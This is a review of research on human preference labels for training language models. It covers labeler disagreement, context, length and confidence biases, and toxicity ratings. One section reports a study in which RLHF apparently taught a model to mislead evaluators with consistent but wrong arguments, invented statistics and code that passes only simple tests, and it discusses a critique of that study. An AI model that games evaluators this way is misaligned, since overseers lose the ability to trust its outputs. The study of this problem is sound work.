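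The practice session seems more likely, since most people who mention PostgreSQL by name probably want to use it. But a labeler who doesn't recognise `postgres=#` would see only a string of symbols followed by a slightly rude question. Wang and colleagues write that they filtered out prompts containing code because their labelers lacked coding expertise. This prompt contains no code, so the filter didn't remove it. Two labelers could therefore disagree because they imagined different users, or because only one of them recognised what the response was imitating.

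Checking the facts doesn't settle this kind of case. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if the user means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if they mean Malaysia as formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The same problem arises in search. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) reports texts that one person had judged irrelevant to a query but that were perfectly relevant under another reading of it.

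Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, without having to choose a winner. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more judges. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The 79% figure is therefore not strong evidence that several readings were valid. The study does show that people often find more than one response good enough, at least on prompts about contested local topics, and that a forced choice hides this.

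### Ten reasons for diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues studied why labelers disagree, using two datasets that keep each labeler's answer. One of them, MultiPref, has about 10,500 pairs of responses. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's labelers also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, but Zhang and colleagues used the overall preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
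|---|---|---|
| Labelers per pair | Four: two ordinary crowdworkers and two with a relevant graduate degree | Three, plus two more if their helpfulness scores were far apart |
| What they recorded | The better response or a tie, and whether it was slightly or significantly better | A helpfulness score for each response |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

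HelpSteer2's labelers did not say which response they preferred, so Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. They treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. They also restored about 2,000 pairs that the public release had left out because labelers disagreed too much.

They then selected pairs with diverging preferences, meaning that labelers chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. A pair didn't count if two labelers slightly preferred A and two slightly preferred B, but it would have counted if one of the four had rated their choice "significantly better" instead.

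Four people have more chances to disagree than three, so the gap between 39% and 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's labelers were less consistent. If each labeler has a 10% chance of siding with the less popular response, three labelers will split on 27% of pairs and four on 34%.

The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
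|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The postgresql server | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, for readers with different backgrounds | 10% | 10% |
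| Refusal on safety grounds | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A sum written as "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A maths answer that names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

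The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because a pair can have several causes. The refusal rows differ greatly between the datasets, probably because MultiPref took some of its prompts from an Anthropic harmlessness dataset, which contains many requests that a model might refuse.

Only one row mentions an unclear task, but several others also require guessing what the user wanted. The user who typed the garbled sum almost certainly meant 3 × 9 − 7, which is 20, so a response that calls it impossible to evaluate misses an easy inference. A labeler who prefers the simpler account of Schrödinger's cat may be picturing a beginner. One who prefers 53 words on necklaces may be picturing a user in a shop, or may just dislike long answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to individual tastes, but the labels don't show whether labelers were applying their own tastes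 or the user's.

The researchers assigned the causes themselves, and they didn't always agree. Three of them independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A measure that counts overlapping sets as partial agreement gave 0.68 and 0.62. The samples were also small. If a cause accounts for 20% of a sample of 50 to 100 pairs, its share of the whole dataset could easily be anywhere from 12% to 30%.

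### How much of this is carelessness?

Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that labelers diverge mainly because some of them don't read properly, and their table seems to support them. A careless labeler would be likely to miss errors in a response, but errors played a part in only 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

But these shares are weak evidence of how many labelers were careless. The errors row includes careful judgments, because some labelers notice an error and forgive it, and the other rows may include careless ones. Suppose one labeler picks the short answer to the necklace question at random, while the others prefer the long one. A researcher looking for a cause will see that one answer has 356 words and the other 53, and will attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can nearly always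 find a plausible cause other than carelessness. Coding some pairs on which labelers agreed would have helped show whether such differences were less common there.

A better test is whether more qualified labelers agree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that MultiPref's two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the experts and crowdworkers still chose opposite responses 9.2% of the time. Random mistakes could produce that figure only if each labeler picked the wrong response about 18% of the time. That is the same error rate as guessing blindly on more than a third of pairs, which is high for people who had passed a screening.

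*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked how labelers read by blurring the prompt and both responses, so that people had to move the mouse over the text to reveal it. The 300 labelers judged 1,000 pairs for helpfulness, with three labelers per pair. They tended to skip the later parts of responses, so they could miss a key warning at the end. They went back to the prompt in only 26% of cases, although it was their only evidence of what the user wanted. Labelers who re-read the text agreed with each other more often, as one would expect if carelessness causes some of the disagreement. But longer reading times went with less agreement, so labelers who disagreed had not generally rushed.

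In one of their examples, a user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other drifted into mayonnaise and its use as a weapon. The labeler spent unusually long on the remark about the weapon, then chose the mayonnaise response as the more helpful. That choice is hard to explain as either haste or a different view of what the user wanted.

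For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues at first measured a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the guideline, including how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear, which suggests that some labelers had been confused rather than careless. However, the increase is hard to interpret because they also removed labelers who often disagreed with others and kept only the three closest labels for each response, which raises agreement whatever the cause. Nvidia kept a similar filter for the successor dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that labelers missed something important. The filter removes both kinds of pair without distinguishing between them.

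Carelessness probably explains more of the divergence than the errors row suggests. But it doesn't explain cases like the PostgreSQL prompt, where two attentive labelers could each defend their choice, so firing the inattentive ones wouldn't remove those disagreements.

### Telling labelers more about the user

If labelers disagree because they imagine different users, describing one user to all of them should help them agree. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by using language models to invent the missing details as follow-up questions and answers. For the coffee query, a question might be whether the user has hypertension, and the answer might be yes. Three people then compared each pair of responses, with or without these details.

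When labelers didn't see the details, 66% to 71% of their verdicts matched the majority verdict on the pair, depending on which models had written the responses. When they did, 71% to 75% matched for the same kind of responses, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The measure also overstates agreement. Three people flipping coins would match their own majority 75% of the time on average, because at least two of them always agree. If one answer in ten were a tie, guessing would still give about 69%.

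Labelers who weren't given details of the user's needs agreed about as often as if they had guessed at random. The task was unusually hard because the researchers had picked models of similar quality and queries that needed more information. The details were more useful when one response met more of the stated needs than the other. In those cases, 79% to 82% of verdicts matched the majority. Labelers who saw the details also cited style and other surface features less often as reasons for their choice.

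These users were invented, so higher agreement shows only that labelers were picturing the same person, who might be nothing like the person who wrote the query. *Context Does Matter* (2024) reported that labelers also agreed more about whether a chatbot's reply was useful when they could see more of the real conversation before it.

Another approach is to state the user's preference and ask for a judgment in light of it, as *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposed. Labelers who know what a user wants can still disagree about which replies provide it. In *PairPref* (2026), two labelers read 400 situations, each with a stated preference, and agreed 99% of the time on whether the preference applied. When they had to select all the acceptable replies, they chose exactly the same set in only 62% of situations, though this is a strict test because a single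 extra reply counts as disagreement.

Developers can also draw on the user's history. OpenAI, for example, shows Project Lily contractors a summary of what a user has used ChatGPT for. But past habits may be a poor guide to a new request. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys jokes and emojis in everyday chat but now needs a letter asking a court clerk for more time.

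*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether using a user's history improves responses by asking 87 people to judge responses to their own past queries. When the model had facts about the user and instructions to use them where appropriate, people preferred its response 39% of the time. They preferred the response written without those facts 42% of the time, and rated the rest about equal. When the instructions were to personalise as much as possible, people preferred the response without the facts by 49% to 35%. A language model judge given the same facts predicted people's clear preferences only 60% of the time.

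Asking the users themselves avoids having to guess what a stranger wanted, though users are not always reliable judges of their own wishes. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, labelers tried to predict the ratings that participants had given in their own conversations. One labeler happened to be the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks after the original chat, this person correctly predicted 60% of their own choices between responses, and an average of 64% of other participants' choices in the remaining six conversations.

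## Accuracy, confidence and length: what sways an overall verdict

A labeler who knows exactly what a user wanted still has to judge whether the response is true. Some errors can be found using only the prompt, the response and common knowledge, while others take expertise or research. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) includes several responses to a request for a sloe gin recipe. One opened with a disclaimer about not knowing much about sloe gin and offered ordinary gin instead, made from a mixture "distilled to remove the alcohol". A labeler needs only common knowledge to spot that error, because gin is alcoholic. Another response was a tidy recipe that called for "500g of sloes (prune plums)". Sloes are the small, sour fruit of the blackthorn, not prune plums, but a labeler unfamiliar with sloes would probably miss the mistake.

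An overall verdict can reflect only the errors the labeler finds. If nobody notices an error in a recipe, the recipe gets the same label as a correct one, and the reward model learns to score it just as highly.

### How much factual errors cost a response

Hosking and colleagues used two groups of crowdworkers to measure how far overall scores reflect particular errors. One group checked each response for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, repetition, factual mistakes and "inconsistency", which meant misstating something in the prompt. The other group never saw this list and scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

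The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off the overall score. Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less, so a response with factual errors could still score well.

This could mean that people don't much care about facts, or that they don't find the mistakes. A refusal is easy to spot, while a factual error may take several minutes to confirm. The crowdworkers' marks reflected this difference, scoring 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A regression tends to give too little weight to an error that is measured unreliably, however much people care about it, so the low weight for factual errors is weak evidence that people don't care about them.

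A halo effect also seems to have influenced the marks for factual errors. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but should have been as factually accurate as the others, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them.

### Confident wording

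In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how sure the responses sounded. In an instruction hidden from the crowdworkers, they told the model to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a smaller sample to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
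|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, about a fifth of that rate in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. They had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The cautious responses may really have contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

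The researchers' own error rates are imprecise because they appear to come from only 50 to 60 responses per style. At that size, 24.6% and 20.3% would be about 14 errors and 12, a difference too small to show that assertive responses were less accurate than ordinary ones. But the crowdworkers reported far fewer errors as the wording became more confident, while the researchers found no sign in their own checks that errors had become rarer.

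Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall score. Part of this correlation may be justified, since a confident tone is appropriate when a model is likely to be right. But a reward model fitted to such scores would still learn to reward a confident tone, whether or not the answer is correct. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2 13B, an RLHF model from Meta, which sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. They treat this finding as preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

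### Training a model to win approval

If labelers reward responses for looking accurate, RLHF could make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge responses from the same model before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

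The researchers used two reward models for the passage questions. They trained one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses, and the other on human judgments of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

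| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong responses that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the model was correct. Evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

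After RLHF, the model's wrong responses were harder to recognize. Before, it might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, a contradiction evaluators could see in the text. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

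The time limit probably explains much of the evaluators' trouble with the passages. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with three minutes had to search for a relevant paragraph or trust the argument. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes, so lack of effort doesn't explain that result.

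Later work has cast doubt on what caused the change. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training program had cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. In 86% to 88% of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The language model could therefore learn to sound right, with little chance of learning to answer correctly.

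Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, a newer language model and the full passage for both networks. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards.

Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that real labelers don't have time to check long documents either, and that many companies truncate texts in training. The point about labelers is fair, because a reward model that isn't given the passage crudely imitates a labeler who can't read it in time. But that doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model that answers the question.

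The human study is therefore still good evidence that people accept persuasive wrong answers when they can't check them, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to write such answers. The programming result has held up better. The training program truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but even the critics would be surprised if that explained most of the effect.

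### Length and formatting

A labeler can also see how long a response is without checking anything in it. In Hosking and colleagues' data, longer responses got higher scores until they became repetitive. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected. Neither result shows that people like length for its own sake, because a longer response may also contain more of what the user needs.

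Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a better comparison in *HREF*. They paired responses from various models with responses from one fixed model, choosing them so that the fixed model's response was longer about half the time. Labelers spent about three minutes on each judgment. Always picking the longer response would have matched their choices 43.1% of the time, and always picking the shorter one 53.2%.

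The results depended on the task. When the answer was in a text that the user had supplied, the "longer" rule matched 28.3% of choices and the "shorter" rule matched 65.6%. When the task was to combine several documents, the "longer" rule matched 54.8% and the "shorter" rule 42.8%. These labelers seem to have wanted length where the task called for it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares human and AI judges in several languages. Its human judges of relevance in Hindi preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time, so a developer shouldn't assume that one group's habits apply to another.

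Even a slight preference for longer responses can matter, because training may exaggerate it. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes models trained on the MultiPref labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that doesn't use a separate reward model. Responses became 96 tokens longer in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer in one with 8 billion.

Reward models can also prefer a wrong response because it is better presented. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported results on RM-Bench, a test in which two responses differ by a small but decisive change in content. An earlier reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, picked the correct response 71.9% of the time when both had the same style, but only 42.1% of the time when the wrong response had the more attractive style. The best model trained on the paper's new data without its flipped labels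 scored 95.0% and 86.5%, which suggests that better data can remove much of this weakness.

### Correcting a comparison for length

Researchers who compare two models can correct for length by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ × d)))

Here r_A and r_B are the strengths of the two models, and d is a measure of how much longer A's response is than B's, for example the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. γ measures how much length affects the choices, and researchers estimate it together with the strengths from comparisons among many models. To compare the models at equal length, they set d to 0.

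Suppose model A's responses are twice as long as model B's and win 65% of the time. This win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.62, and d is 1/3. If γ is 1.2, length accounts for 0.40 of the lead and leaves 0.22, so the formula predicts that A would win about 55% of the time at equal length. Similar terms can correct for headings, lists and bold text. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a length correction lowered one model's score on a set of hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30, with the responses and the judge's verdicts unchanged.

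The formula doesn't separate a taste for length from a good reason to prefer a longer response. Adding a missing legal warning to an answer about eviction makes it both longer and better, and γ may include some of that benefit. *BA-DPO* gives an idea of the size of the problem. Counting every win for the longer response in MultiPref as bias gave an estimate of 0.99, while adjusting the estimate during training gave values between 0.69 and 0.81.

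Overcorrecting for length can also do harm. One method that *BA-DPO* tested removed 77% to 89% of the extra length, but the resulting model favoured the shorter response more than the labelers did. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites corrections that weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer response. Correcting a comparison between finished models is safer than correcting the training, because researchers can publish the scores both with and without the correction.

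### Why correctness and helpfulness scores nearly coincide

HelpSteer2 seems to contradict the finding that overall scores under-represent factual errors. Its correctness and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer dataset, while response length and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.08. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy now matters more because nearly all the responses are coherent.

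However, a correctness score records only the errors the labeler noticed. Suppose 25 of 100 responses contain a serious factual error and a labeler notices five of them, roughly the proportion in Hosking and colleagues' ordinary responses. The labeler gives those five low scores for both correctness and helpfulness, and gives the other 95 full marks on both. The correctness and helpfulness scores then correlate perfectly, but the helpfulness scores correlate with the responses' actual accuracy at only about 0.40.

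So people can give great weight to accuracy and still reward many inaccurate responses, because they judge by the accuracy they perceive. The two studies' designs probably widened the gap between their results. In HelpSteer2, the same labeler scored both correctness and helpfulness, whereas Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another score overall quality. They also asked the group marking errors for overall scores, which matched the errors more closely than the scores from people who had never seen the list of errors.

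Nvidia's selection of data may also have affected the results. It left out prompts with code, which removed a kind of error that non-programmers would often miss, and it kept only about half of all annotations in the final dataset. The low correlation with length is also weak evidence about choices between two responses to the same prompt, because it pools all the prompts, and a one-word answer to a yes/no question and a long essay can both deserve a 4.

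### Experts, research and AI assistance

If labelers miss errors because they lack knowledge, hiring experts could help. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to judge work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the work at three intended levels of quality. Attorneys who compared two pieces chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored each piece against a detailed list of criteria, their scores put the pair in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long as comparing.

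Some of the misses may not be the attorneys' fault, because the researchers based the correct order on their instructions to the model, and a piece intended to be worse may sometimes have turned out better. Expert judgments are also expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the attorneys' time at about $48,500 for about 3,070 judgments, or roughly $16 each.

Liu and colleagues instead required labelers to check facts with a search engine. Labelers could also consult language models, which ran code for them, but they had to make the final judgment themselves. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents. The researchers later had some of the verified pairs relabelled in different ways and measured how often the new labels matched the verified ones.

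| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people together, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

AI assistance helped much more on objective pairs, where there was something to check, than on subjective ones. Subjective pairs showed a large gain only when the models were also given examples. But the comparison favours AI assistance, because the people who produced the verified labels had used search engines and language models. If a model led them to a wrong label, a similar model could lead to the same label again, and it would count as correct.

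A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is less circular. They trained reward models on data that people had checked with different amounts of help, and measured the models' average score on public tests, some of which have known right answers. The score rose from a baseline of 71.0 by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had guidance written for each pair, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI tools. In a related test, filtering the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points.

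AI assistants have their own biases, though. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called two responses equal and an AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. The judges also tended to favour the response shown first, including when asked which was more truthful. A labeler who uses such a judge to settle a close call may therefore pick up a bias toward longer or first-placed responses. Looking up a source avoids this, but Liu and colleagues didn't test search engines and AI assistants separately, so it is unclear how much of the 3.2-point gain came from each.

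## Toxicity and harm: whose offence and which danger

A developer may not want a model to write a response that insults someone or helps someone do damage, even if the response is accurate and a suitable length. Labelers usually record these problems with a tag such as "toxic", "harmful" or "unsafe", which can refer to at least four different things.

Toxicity usually means rude wording. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) uses a common definition, under which a comment is toxic if it is impolite, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people away from the conversation. Hate speech attacks people because of an identity such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and it can be polite. Dangerous information helps someone cause injury or damage, whatever its tone. A response fails to discourage harm if it goes along with a dangerous plan the user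 mentions, even if it gives the user no new information.

| Response | Rude wording | Hatred of a group | Dangerous information | Failure to discourage harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A history answer quotes a slur from a 1920s newspaper | Only in the quotation | No | No | No |
| The user asks for an insult for the villain of a play, and gets one | Yes, between characters | Only if the villain attacks a group | No | No |
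| A courteous answer explains how to bypass a boiler's safety cut-off | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it gives no warning |
| A gay user asks for a poster for a "queer book club", and the poster uses the word | Depends on the reader | No | No | No |
| A user who has been drinking asks for the quickest drive home, and gets the route | No | No | No | Yes |

A labeler who tags the first response because of the slur teaches the reward model to penalise the word, and the language model may then leave out what the newspaper printed. The play is harder to judge. OpenAssistant asked labelers how polite a message was "towards the person addressed", which could mean the user, who wanted the insult, or the character being insulted. If the villain is a racist, the line may need to express hatred that neither the user nor the model endorses.

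"Queer" was an insult that many of the people it targeted now use for themselves, though some still dislike it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that communities differ in their attitudes to such reclaimed language and that automated moderation doesn't capture these differences. A labeler who doesn't know who made the request has to guess whether the word is friendly.

People also find it hard to separate rudeness from hatred. In HateXplain, labelers sorted social media posts into "normal", "offensive" and "hate speech". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, labelers disagreed on 68% of the posts with the final label "offensive", compared with 51% for "hate speech" and 36% for "normal". Some of that gap comes from the scale, because "offensive" is the middle category and labelers can depart from it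 in either direction. But in 43% of the contested test posts, every labeler chose either "offensive" or "hate speech", so a single "unsafe" label would have hidden their disagreement.

### One "yes" out of sixteen

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how a developer can end up with such a tag even after asking detailed questions. The researchers used 350 short conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Each of 104 Americans judged every conversation on 16 safety questions, not counting 19 people whom the researchers dropped for careless work. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy, and promotion of things such as brands and celebrities.

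If a labeler answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was "unsafe". A labeler who thought the chatbot had promoted a brand of shoes therefore gave the same verdict as one who thought it had incited hatred. The rule also lets small errors accumulate. If a labeler wrongly answers "yes" to each question 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will judge about 28% of harmless conversations "unsafe" after 16 questions. The published data include the answers to each question, so researchers don't have to rely on the overall verdict.

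A single question can also combine different kinds of harm. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people's answers, includes questions based on the related DICES-990 data. One asks whether a chatbot's last reply is unsafe for any reason, be it harmful content, bias or misinformation. The reply is "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Someone might answer "yes" only because the chatbot sounds sulky.

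Google's safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Many labelers may have agreed with the experts on those 30%, because a conversation that 45 of 104 people call unsafe can still get a "safe" majority. However, *IYKYK* cites an earlier study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did. The DICES experts wrote the labelling rules, so they may have been applying a company policy that the crowd didn't share.

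### Beliefs and offence

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked who finds which kinds of text toxic. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts: five with racist content about Black people, five in African American English and five with swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a scale for racist beliefs that measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

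| Labeler's characteristic | Correlation with offensiveness rating, anti-Black posts | Correlation with offensiveness rating, swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | No clear link |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Belief in one "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Conservative labelers found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal labelers did, but the swearing more offensive, so neither group was stricter overall. A developer who recruited more conservatives would get a model that swears less and tolerates more racism, and the same "toxic" tag would cover both changes.

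A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in people's average ratings of the five posts. The effect is large but partly circular. One of the posts plays down anti-Black racism, and the belief scale measures much the same attitude, so people who score high on the scale are likely to agree with that post and unlikely to find it offensive.

Race mattered less. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time. The two groups did not clearly differ in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

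In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Their beliefs were linked to their ratings less strongly than in the first study, but mostly in the same direction, and conservatives now rated African American English as both more offensive and more racist. Conservatives rated posts containing a reclaimed racial slur as more racist by 0.47, compared with 0.21 for African American English posts overall. A labeler might give the posts with the slur higher racism ratings because they react to the word alone or because they think nobody should use it.

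### Labelers who share an identity

Goyal and colleagues recruited three groups of American labelers: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group judged each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had picked two thirds of the comments because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people.

On average, the groups barely differed. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, so if an LGBTQ labeler has a 10% chance of doing so, a control labeler has a 9.6% chance. The control and African American groups showed no reliable difference on toxicity. The largest gap was for threats, where the control group's odds were 0.71 times the African American group's. But African American labelers were slightly less likely than the control group to label a comment an insult. All the labelers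 had passed a screening test that explained their mistakes to them, which may have brought the groups closer together.

The groups differed more on particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the African American group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the percentage was almost the same for the LGBTQ group. The differences were about equally split between ratings above and below the control group's. Four of five control labelers, but no LGBTQ labeler, called this comment toxic: "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Another comment said the story had failed to mention that "the killer was black and the victims were white". All five African American labelers called it toxic, and none of the control group did.

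These examples are persuasive because one can see why the groups might read them differently, but they are also among the most extreme of 25,500 comments. If everyone in all three groups were equally likely to say "toxic" or "not toxic", all five people in one group would disagree with all five in another on one comment in 512, on average. Goyal and colleagues didn't compare two control groups, which would have shown how much of the 12% was chance. They found that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity, against about 49% of those with no gap. However, comments about identity may divide people within every group, which would also produce larger gaps by chance.

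### How much group membership explains

The PluriHarms data from 2026 allow a more direct estimate, because each of 100 Americans rated all 150 prompts. Li and colleagues found that the labelers' traits, including age, gender, politics, education and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings. Including combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. Because everyone rated the same prompts, these shares can roughly be added, which leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained. The remainder includes personal standards, overlooked features of the prompts, and inconsistency, since one person's harm ratings can change with a prompt's wording.

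Even the 2.3% may be mostly chance. The analysis allowed for differences between prompts, but not for each person having supplied 150 ratings. With only 100 people, ten traits that had nothing to do with harm would still account for about 10% of the variance in people's average ratings. If differences between people make up a fifth of all the variance, those traits would account for about 2% of the total.

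Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence that individuals differ. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the whole group's average ratings instead. People therefore seem to have their own standards that last at least through one study, although some of the improvement may come from learning that a person rarely uses the top of the scale.

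Studies of offensive language also find that group effects are small and depend on the text. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) had 262 people rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Black participants' ratings were 0.29 points higher than white participants', while women and men showed no clear difference. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) found that men gave higher ratings than women (1.77 against 1.58) in a sample of 1,000 ratings from the same data. Women gave higher ratings than men to the anti-Black posts used by Sap and colleagues.

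Labelers' opinions seem more useful than their demographic group for predicting their toxicity ratings. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted ratings about as well with demographics guessed from labelers' survey answers as with their real demographics. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two labeler characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three parts of the data: whether the person was fine with seeing the post, and whether they wanted it removed. Both are nearly toxicity ratings themselves, so they explain little.

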